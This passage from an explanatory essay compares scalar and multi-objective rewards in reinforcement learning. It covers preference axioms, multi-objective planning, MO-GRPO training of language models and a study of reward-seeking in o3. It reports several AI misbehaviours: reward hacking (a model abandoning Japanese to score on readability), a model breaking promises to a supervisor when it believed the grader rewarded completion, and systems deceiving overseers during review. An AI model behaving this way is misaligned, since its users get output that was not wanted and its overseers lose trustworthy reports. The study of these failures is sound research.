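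SER is harder to accommodate. A and B each score 0 for the user who looks at the smaller number, so they are equally good. Independence then requires them to remain equally good when each is mixed half and half with A. But mixing A with itself gives A again, which scores 0, while mixing B with A gives the coin toss, which scores 5. No scalar reward can express this preference, even one that depends on the whole history, because the expected reward of a coin toss is always the average of the rewards for A and B.

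A defender of scalar rewards could say that the designer has made each run too short. Suppose the agent runs once a day for 30 days, and the user cares about the smaller of two monthly averages. If the whole month counts as one history, the utility applies to that history and independence holds again. Alternating between A and B then scores 5, and choosing C every day scores 4. Tossing the coin every day has an expected utility of about 4.28, because heads and tails rarely balance exactly. So a scalar reward suffices if the agent can remember earlier days.

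This answer works for the flexible commuter, but not for every case. A parent with one sweet and two children may think tossing a coin is better than giving the sweet to either child, even if the choice arises only once. Some people would call this preference irrational and others fair, and the axioms can't settle who is right.

Lexicographic priorities violate continuity. A user who cares first about the average of the first number, and uses the average of the second only to break ties, ranks the outcomes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) in that order. Continuity then requires some gamble between (1, 0) and (0, 0) to be exactly as good as (0, 1). But a gamble with any chance of (1, 0), however small, has a higher first average than (0, 1) and is therefore better, while a gamble with no chance of it gives (0, 0), which is worse.

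Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a power company wants to maximize profit while keeping average emissions within a cap. It prefers schedule X, which earns 1 and is exactly at the cap, to schedule Y, which earns 10 but is one unit over. If each is mixed half and half with Z, which earns nothing and is one unit under, the mixture with X earns 0.5 on average and the mixture with Y earns 5. Both mixtures stay within the cap, so the company now prefers the one with Y, which violates independence.

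| Preference | Axiom it violates | Can a scalar reward express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known weighted sum | None | Yes, from the latest step alone |
| Known non-linear utility under ESR | Temporal indifference | Yes, with the history or running total |
| Smaller number under SER | Independence | No, unless many runs count as one history |
| Lexicographic priorities | Continuity | No, although a large weight may find the same best policy |
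| Values that can't be compared | Completeness | No |

The reply is right that a scalar reward can't express some preferences, such as lexicographic priorities. Its point about weighted sums is also correct but doesn't apply to scalar rewards in general. Neither point refutes the hypothesis that reward is enough for intelligence, which requires only that some scalar reward produces the relevant abilities.

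### Hunger, thirst and a single number

If vector rewards are important for intelligence, animals should show signs of them, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that they do. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals seek food, water, sex and company without necessarily having any idea of reproduction as a goal. Even the appetite for salt depends on several signals, including taste and the concentration of the blood. Humans also seem to have several distinct motivations. Vamplew and colleagues cite research that found ten distinct values across cultures, including security, benevolence and hedonism.

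They consider whether the brain combines all this into one number. A region behind the forehead, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, may represent the value of different things on something like a common scale. But food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so their relative values keep changing. The authors think this limits any account with a single objective.

It doesn't rule out a scalar reward, however, because the reward can depend on the animal's state. Silver and colleagues define the agent as the decision-maker alone and count its body as part of the environment, so hunger and thirst are simply facts about the environment. Suppose the reward at each step is

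−(hunger² + thirst²)

At hunger 6 and thirst 2, food that lowers hunger by one raises the reward by 36 − 25 = 11, and a drink that lowers thirst by one raises the reward by 4 − 1 = 3. At hunger 2 and thirst 6, the food raises the reward by 3 and the drink by 11. The relative value of food and drink changes with the animal's needs, but the reward is always a single number.

"Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" also argues that pain and hunger can't share a signal because pain needs a response right away and hunger can wait for hours. A scalar reward can also handle this, with a large immediate penalty for pain and a slowly growing one for hunger.

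This doesn't show that brains compute such a number. The evidence for many separate signals is good, and the authors offer a plausible reason for them. The benefits of a nutrient come long after the meal, while taste provides feedback immediately, so an animal with taste can learn faster. But they also admit that evolution, with the single objective of reproduction, produced creatures with several objectives. They reply that engineers would do better to design several rewards than to wait for an agent to develop its own, and grant that this practical advice is not an argument against the hypothesis.

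Their remark that people hold "irreconcilable" moral objectives is more promising. If someone can neither rank two values nor call them equally good, the ranking is incomplete, and changing the weights with the state doesn't help.

### Work on the limits of reward since 2021

Precup and Singh, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", also helped to find limits of scalar reward in the same year. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state and action. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. The two policies that take the same action in both states are then optimal as well, so no reward of this kind separates the acceptable policies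 from the others.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the example with two rewards. Each time the agent takes the second action, the first reward is 1 and the second reward is −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always takes the second action has a return of (10, −10), and one that never does has (0, 0). The designer requires a return of at least 2 from the first reward and at least −8 from the second, and only the two mixed policies meet both requirements. Miura proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies (ones that involve no chance), some list of rewards with minimum returns like these picks out that set, as long as no acceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions exactly as often as an unacceptable one.

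This is the clearest formal support for the claim that vectors express more than scalars, but it has some limits as evidence for the reply. Miura treats the rewards as thresholds the agent must meet, not quantities to maximise. The reward vector may also need as many entries as there are unacceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state example to temporal indifference, so a scalar reward would work too if the agent's state included enough of its history.

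In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), two of whom work at Google DeepMind, discuss incomparable values. They point out that using a scalar reward commits a person's goal to all five axioms, including completeness, although some philosophers think values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. They want researchers to know what they give up by using a reward and to be open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose abandoning rewards.

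A vector reward can represent a user who hasn't decided or can't, because the Pareto front leaves two policies unranked when each is better on a different objective. But once someone supplies a utility function, every pair of policies has a ranking again.

Silver and Sutton have since moved closer to the reply in one respect. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) repeats that a single reward signal may be enough to produce broad intelligence, but adds that pursuing one such signal doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They propose a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction can then be used to adjust how it combines them.

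This has much in common with the multi-objective approach, since there are several measured quantities and the trade-off between them depends on the user. But the network outputs a scalar, so the user never sees a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the agent may have to relearn much of its behaviour if the weighting changes.

Silver now runs a startup, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was valued at $5 billion in September 2026 and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton has co-founded a company called Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls having a goal a central part of intelligence.

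### Separating reward from utility

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues, again including Mannion, extend their approach to problems with only one objective. They propose using the reward to record what happens, such as how much ore a mine produces, and a separate utility function to describe how much the user values the result.

Their example is a mining company that can carry on as usual or commit most of its workforce to risky exploration. If it produces too little, it breaks its contracts and pays a penalty p. It also suffers some harm to its reputation, h, which is hard to estimate. The utility is

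u = d × (amount mined) − c × (p + h)

where d is the value of each unit, and c is 1 if the company breaks its contracts and 0 otherwise.

As an invented example, let d be 1 and p be 30. Business as usual produces 100 units and meets the contracts, for a utility of 100. Exploration produces either 240 or 40 units with equal probability, and 40 is too few to meet the contracts. Its expected utility is ½ × 240 + ½ × (40 − 30 − h) = 125 − h/2, so exploration is better if h is below 50. An agent with a fixed scalar reward has to assume a value of h before it starts to learn. The authors would instead have it learn policies for many values of h at once and let the managers choose among them.

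They also count the discount factor γ as part of the user's utility, though it usually looks like a technical detail, because it determines whether an agent prefers a small gold nugget nearby or a large one far away. The same goes for how much risk the agent should take. They also suggest a utility that falls once the agent has collected more than a target amount, to discourage it from taking more than it needs. They acknowledge that a designer could get the same behaviour by rewriting the reward, but then the agent couldn't learn policies for several targets at once.

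They again reject the charge that their approach is a special case, because ordinary reinforcement learning is what remains when there is one objective and the utility function leaves the return unchanged. The term "utility-based" isn't meant to imply that only their approach maximises a utility. In their view, the difference is that the developer normally chooses what to optimise before training, whereas their method lets the user compare the resulting policies and then make the final choice.

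This position is more modest than the one in the 2022 reply, and easier to defend. The argument no longer depends on finding a preference that a scalar reward can't express. Even if a suitable scalar exists for every user, the developer may not know which one to use, and the users may not know either until they see what the agent does. The group expects learning many policies to take relatively little extra training, because one neural network can learn them all from shared experience. However, they report no experiments on single-objective problems.

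## The practical guide and the case for safer agents

Two years before "Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning", Mannion and 17 co-authors had already made a practical case for leaving the trade-off to the user. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, wrote for people who have a problem with several objectives and would normally squeeze them into one reward. An engineer who does this gives each event a number, trains the agent, watches what it does, and changes the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. The guide makes five complaints about this routine:

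- It is half blind. The engineer sees only the policies that the attempted rewards happen to produce, and the first acceptable one may be far from the best.
- It gives engineers a decision that belongs to someone else, such as a government. They also have to guess at the effects, since doubling the reward for power output need not double the output.
- It makes the agent's decisions hard to explain.
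- It can't handle every kind of preference.
- When preferences change, the agent needs retraining.

Some evidence supports the first complaint. One study used a single hand-made reward to train a controller to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions on the same task and found better policies.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the complaint about explanations with an imagined robot that smashes a vase. If the owner asks why it didn't swerve, an agent trained on one reward can report only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. An agent with separate rewards could report that swerving would have cut the chance of breaking the vase to almost zero but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then see what to object to. The agent may have overestimated the risk to the dog, or the estimate may have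 been right but the utility function wrong, because a bump would only have annoyed the dog.

An engineer who uses a weighted sum could get much the same explanation by training the agent to predict each part of the sum. But that means keeping the rewards separate, which is a large part of what the guide recommends.

### A reservoir in five steps

The guide's alternative has five steps:

1. Gather all available information about the user's utility.
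2. Decide which kinds of policy to allow.
3. Work out which set of policies the user needs.
4. Choose an algorithm that can find this set.
5. Give the user a way to select from it.

Hayes and colleagues work through an example in which an agent controls a dam. The agent observes how much water is in the reservoir and decides how much to release. If it releases too little, people downstream don't get enough water, and if it stores too much, land upstream may flood. Inflow is too low on average to meet demand, so the agent has a reason to keep the reservoir full.

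For the first step, they assume only that the user wants less flooding and smaller shortages. If the objectives were goods with market prices, a weighted sum would normally be enough. The dam runs every day, so they judge policies by their average results, which is the SER criterion.

For the second step, they rule out policies that choose at random, because one that might empty the reservoir could be catastrophic downstream. This reasoning is weak, because choosing at random between two safe releases wouldn't empty the reservoir, and a policy with no randomness could still cause a flood after heavy rain. A user who can't accept even one catastrophe cares about the outcome of each run, which is a reason to use ESR.

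The third step follows from the first two. If the utility function is unknown and policies can't be random, the user needs a coverage set for the whole Pareto front, including any concave regions.

For the fourth step, they choose an evolutionary algorithm called MONES. Each policy is a small neural network with 50 neurons in its hidden layer. MONES keeps a bell curve for each of the network's parameters and draws policies from these curves. In each of 30 rounds, it draws 50 policies, runs each one ten times, and scores them on their average results. A policy scores 0 if no other in the batch dominates it. MONES then sets those policies aside, gives −1 to those now undominated, and so on. A policy can also gain up to 1 point for differing from the policies most like it. MONES then shifts the bell curves towards the higher-scoring policies.

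In the last round, 11 of the 50 policies were undominated and 48 were reasonably close to the front. For comparison, the researchers ran a single-objective version of the algorithm 30 times with different random weightings. Most of its policies landed near the same point, at −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for water demand. With the same settings, the 30 runs took 450,000 simulations of the dam, compared with 15,000 for MONES.

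A more varied set isn't necessarily more useful, though. MONES is rewarded for variety, and the other policies may have clustered around one point because it is best under most weightings. The comparison covers the spread of the two sets and the training they needed, but not how much utility users would get from each.

In the fifth step, a local council might look through the 11 policies and pick one. People need more help choosing in larger problems. The guide cites work by Luisa Zintgraf and others on a traffic problem with 11 objectives, in which people compared pairs of outcomes and a statistical model inferred their utility.

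The returns that people use to choose a policy may also be wrong, because a learning agent only estimates them. Someone who picks the policy with the best estimate out of many will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the policies in the set separately and thoroughly before anyone chooses one.

### Review and adjust

The guide also describes a cycle called review and adjust, in which people choose a policy, inspect its results, and then choose a different policy or change the objectives. Suppose an agent controls traffic in part of a city, with total pollution as one of its objectives. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school. The designers then split the objective in two, one for overall pollution and one for pollution near sensitive places such as schools and hospitals.

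Changing the weight on total pollution might not have helped. If one policy produces 8 units near the school and 2 elsewhere, and another produces 2 near the school and 8 elsewhere, both total 10, so no weight on the total can distinguish between them.

Unlike in the trial and error that Hayes and colleagues criticize, a user who only wants another trade-off can switch to another policy in the set without retraining. A new objective requires more learning. They suggest keeping a record of the agent's experience so that it can learn about the new objective without going back into the city. Presumably this works only if the record shows where the pollution was.

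*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a small working example that Hadassah Harland and others built in 2023. Their agent learns a set of policies and watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of what they want, and switches to a policy that fits.

### Pebbles, paperclips and missing objectives

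Review and adjust is also central to the safety argument in the 2022 reply to Silver and colleagues. Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if a scalar reward can produce general intelligence, it is not enough to make that intelligence safe. They compare the pebble collector to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent agent that enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make as many paperclips as possible. An agent rewarded only for pebbles would likewise have no reason to care about anything else. A more ordinary example is an agent that trades a household's solar power. It might earn more reward by bluffing or manipulating the market, even though nobody should want it to do so.

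They would give the agent further rewards for things like safety and ethics. They also expect designers to make fewer mistakes with several simple rewards than with one complicated one. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues had argued in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (2021) that designers often have to invent the numbers in a scalar reward. If a self-driving car hits street furniture, should its reward be −10, −100 or −1,000,000? They suggest recording 1 if a collision happens and 0 if it doesn't, and letting the utility function determine how bad a collision is.

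The utility function still needs an arbitrary number to weigh a collision against a late arrival, but people can now find that number and change it without altering the record of what happened.

A more serious weakness is that a list of objectives, like a single summed reward, leaves out any objective nobody thought of. A pebble collector with separate rewards for pebbles and human safety still gets no reward for sparing the crabs on the beach. Long lists are also hard to handle. In their 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues write that a system serving many people needs to cover everything that any of them considers relevant. They add that most existing work handles only two to four objectives, while one well-known theory of human values would require ten.

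The authors answer that a review can add what was missing. This works for the school, because the city can inspect the pollution and change the signals. But a review doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible or if the agent prevents people from correcting it.

### A single utility to maximise

An agent with separate rewards is still a maximiser, because it maximises the utility function the user has chosen. In their January 2022 post, which Mannion did not sign, Vamplew and colleagues recall Sutton saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" after a talk they gave in 2015.

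A sceptical commenter on the post asked what the approach offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. The reply repeated the group's points about trade-offs and changing values, and added that a scalar reward covering everything relevant is very hard to specify. It also suggested treating rival ethical systems as separate objectives and having the agent look for a compromise. Another commenter favoured the multi-objective approach but wanted to go further and build useful models that don't depend purely on maximising reward.

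The reply gives good reasons to keep rewards separate, but it doesn't deal with the danger of maximisation. With a weighted sum, enough pebbles can make up for any amount of harm. Preventing this requires a utility function other than a weighted sum.

Benjamin Smith, another of the twelve authors, tested cautious utility functions with two colleagues in work published in 2023. Under these functions, each further gain adds less utility and each further loss subtracts more. For example, one such function might count a gain of x as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ. A million pebbles then count as 13.8 and a loss of 3 on safety counts as −19.1, so the pebbles don't make up for the loss.

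Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas found that their function avoided some problems that occur when an agent has to meet a fixed safety threshold. In a foraging task with an added resource that didn't run out, their agent collected more of the new resource while giving up very little of the old one. These are small simulated problems, and the result depends on the units. If the designer measures harm in units ten times as large, the same loss becomes 0.3 and the function subtracts only 0.35 for it, less than the 0.69 it adds for a single pebble.

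Vamplew and his co-authors on the post also mention their own experiments on avoiding side effects. For some problems, they found a single-objective agent much harder and slower to tune for safe behavior than a multi-objective one.

### Handing decisions to people

No utility function will cover every situation, so Vamplew and colleagues want agents to recognise when they don't know which trade-off people would prefer. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises it as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. It should ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has no time to do either, so it has to act and report its decision for review.

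An agent can be uncertain about a scalar reward too, so asking for help doesn't require a vector. The vector adds information about which objectives conflict. The agent also has to detect its own uncertainty, and a system that confidently classified the parrot as debris would never ask for help.

After an incident, the agent can explain its choice in terms of each objective, as with the vase and the dog. The authors' post gives the example of a robot that goes left because this takes a few seconds longer but halves the chance of hitting a person. The explanation is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. For reviewers to check what actually happened, the deployed system also needs a way to measure its results on each objective.

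People may also choose badly. They would have trouble comparing hundreds of policies, and Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon point out in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2024) that the whole Pareto front can be too large even to compute. Mannion and colleagues discuss ways to learn people's preferences instead, including demonstrations, comparisons between pairs of outcomes, and large surveys. One such survey, the Moral Machine study, collected tens of millions of answers about dilemmas for self-driving cars, but Mannion and colleagues warn that the results of such surveys may not carry over to real situations.

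Different people will also want different policies. For fairness, Mannion and colleagues suggest an index that sorts people's utilities and gives the most weight to whoever is worst off. Suppose the two numbers for policies A, B and C are the utilities of two people, and the weights are two-thirds for the worse-off person and one-third for the other. A and B then score 3.3 and C scores 4, so C ranks highest. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and different weights could put A or B first.

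### Language models with several rewards

Developers now train language models on several rewards at once, which gives a more realistic test of whether separate rewards reduce reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing what the designers intended. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied a common training method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. With two rewards, R₁ and R₂, it adds them first and then standardises the total:

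A = [(R₁ + R₂) − mean(R₁ + R₂)] / SD(R₁ + R₂)

Here A is the learning signal and SD is the standard deviation within the group. The reward that varies more dominates the total. If R₁ and R₂ are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. The learning signal then has a correlation of 1/5.1 ≈ 0.20 with R₁ and 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98 with R₂, so training does little to improve the model on R₁.

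MO-GRPO standardises each reward before adding them:

A = [R₁ − mean(R₁)] / SD(R₁) + [R₂ − mean(R₂)] / SD(R₂)

Both correlations are now 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

The researchers trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, and two of them to translate it into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it rewrote the English sentence in easier English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The results below show how often another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each trained model's translations to be better than those of the same model before this training.

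| Language and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, MO-GRPO | Preferred, GRPO | Preferred, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 33.2% | 71.7% |

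GRPO made every model less accurate, while MO-GRPO kept accuracy the same or improved it, so MO-GRPO did reduce reward hacking. However, it improved readability less than GRPO did. On Japanese, Llama's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.69 with MO-GRPO, compared with 0.90 with GRPO.

However, MO-GRPO still adds the rewards into a single number, and dividing a reward by its standard deviation amounts to choosing its weight automatically. Ichihara and colleagues therefore provide evidence for keeping rewards separate until they are on a common scale, but not for non-linear utility functions or for letting users choose among policies. Giving the rewards equal influence is also a value judgement, since a user may care much more about accuracy than readability. An answer that exploits flaws in both measures would still score well.

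### Agents that seek the grader's approval

Balancing the rewards doesn't help if the agent's real aim is to please its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

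| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The late version's behaviour depended far more on the grader's supposed preference. In a separate test, the researchers compared the ordinary version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions that other people had trained to cheat for reward. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

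The problem probably applies to vector rewards too, although this experiment didn't test them. A separate reward for honesty still comes from a grader, and an agent can aim for that grader's approval instead of being honest. The 9% figure suggests that rewarding honesty could improve behaviour when the agent expects someone to check, but it isn't evidence of how the agent behaves otherwise. The authors' post suggests using several independently designed rewards to guard against mistakes, which would make it harder to exploit a flaw in any one of them, but a capable agent might learn what satisfies them all.

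Review and adjust has the same weakness, since an agent that seeks approval has a reason to look good during a review. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers, or that its reasoning might be too complex for people to understand. They still think oversight is worth attempting and that separate objectives would make such a system more transparent, but they concede that this may not make it manageable. Their version of the cycle also allows the system to act as its own overseer, which would be no safeguard against deception.
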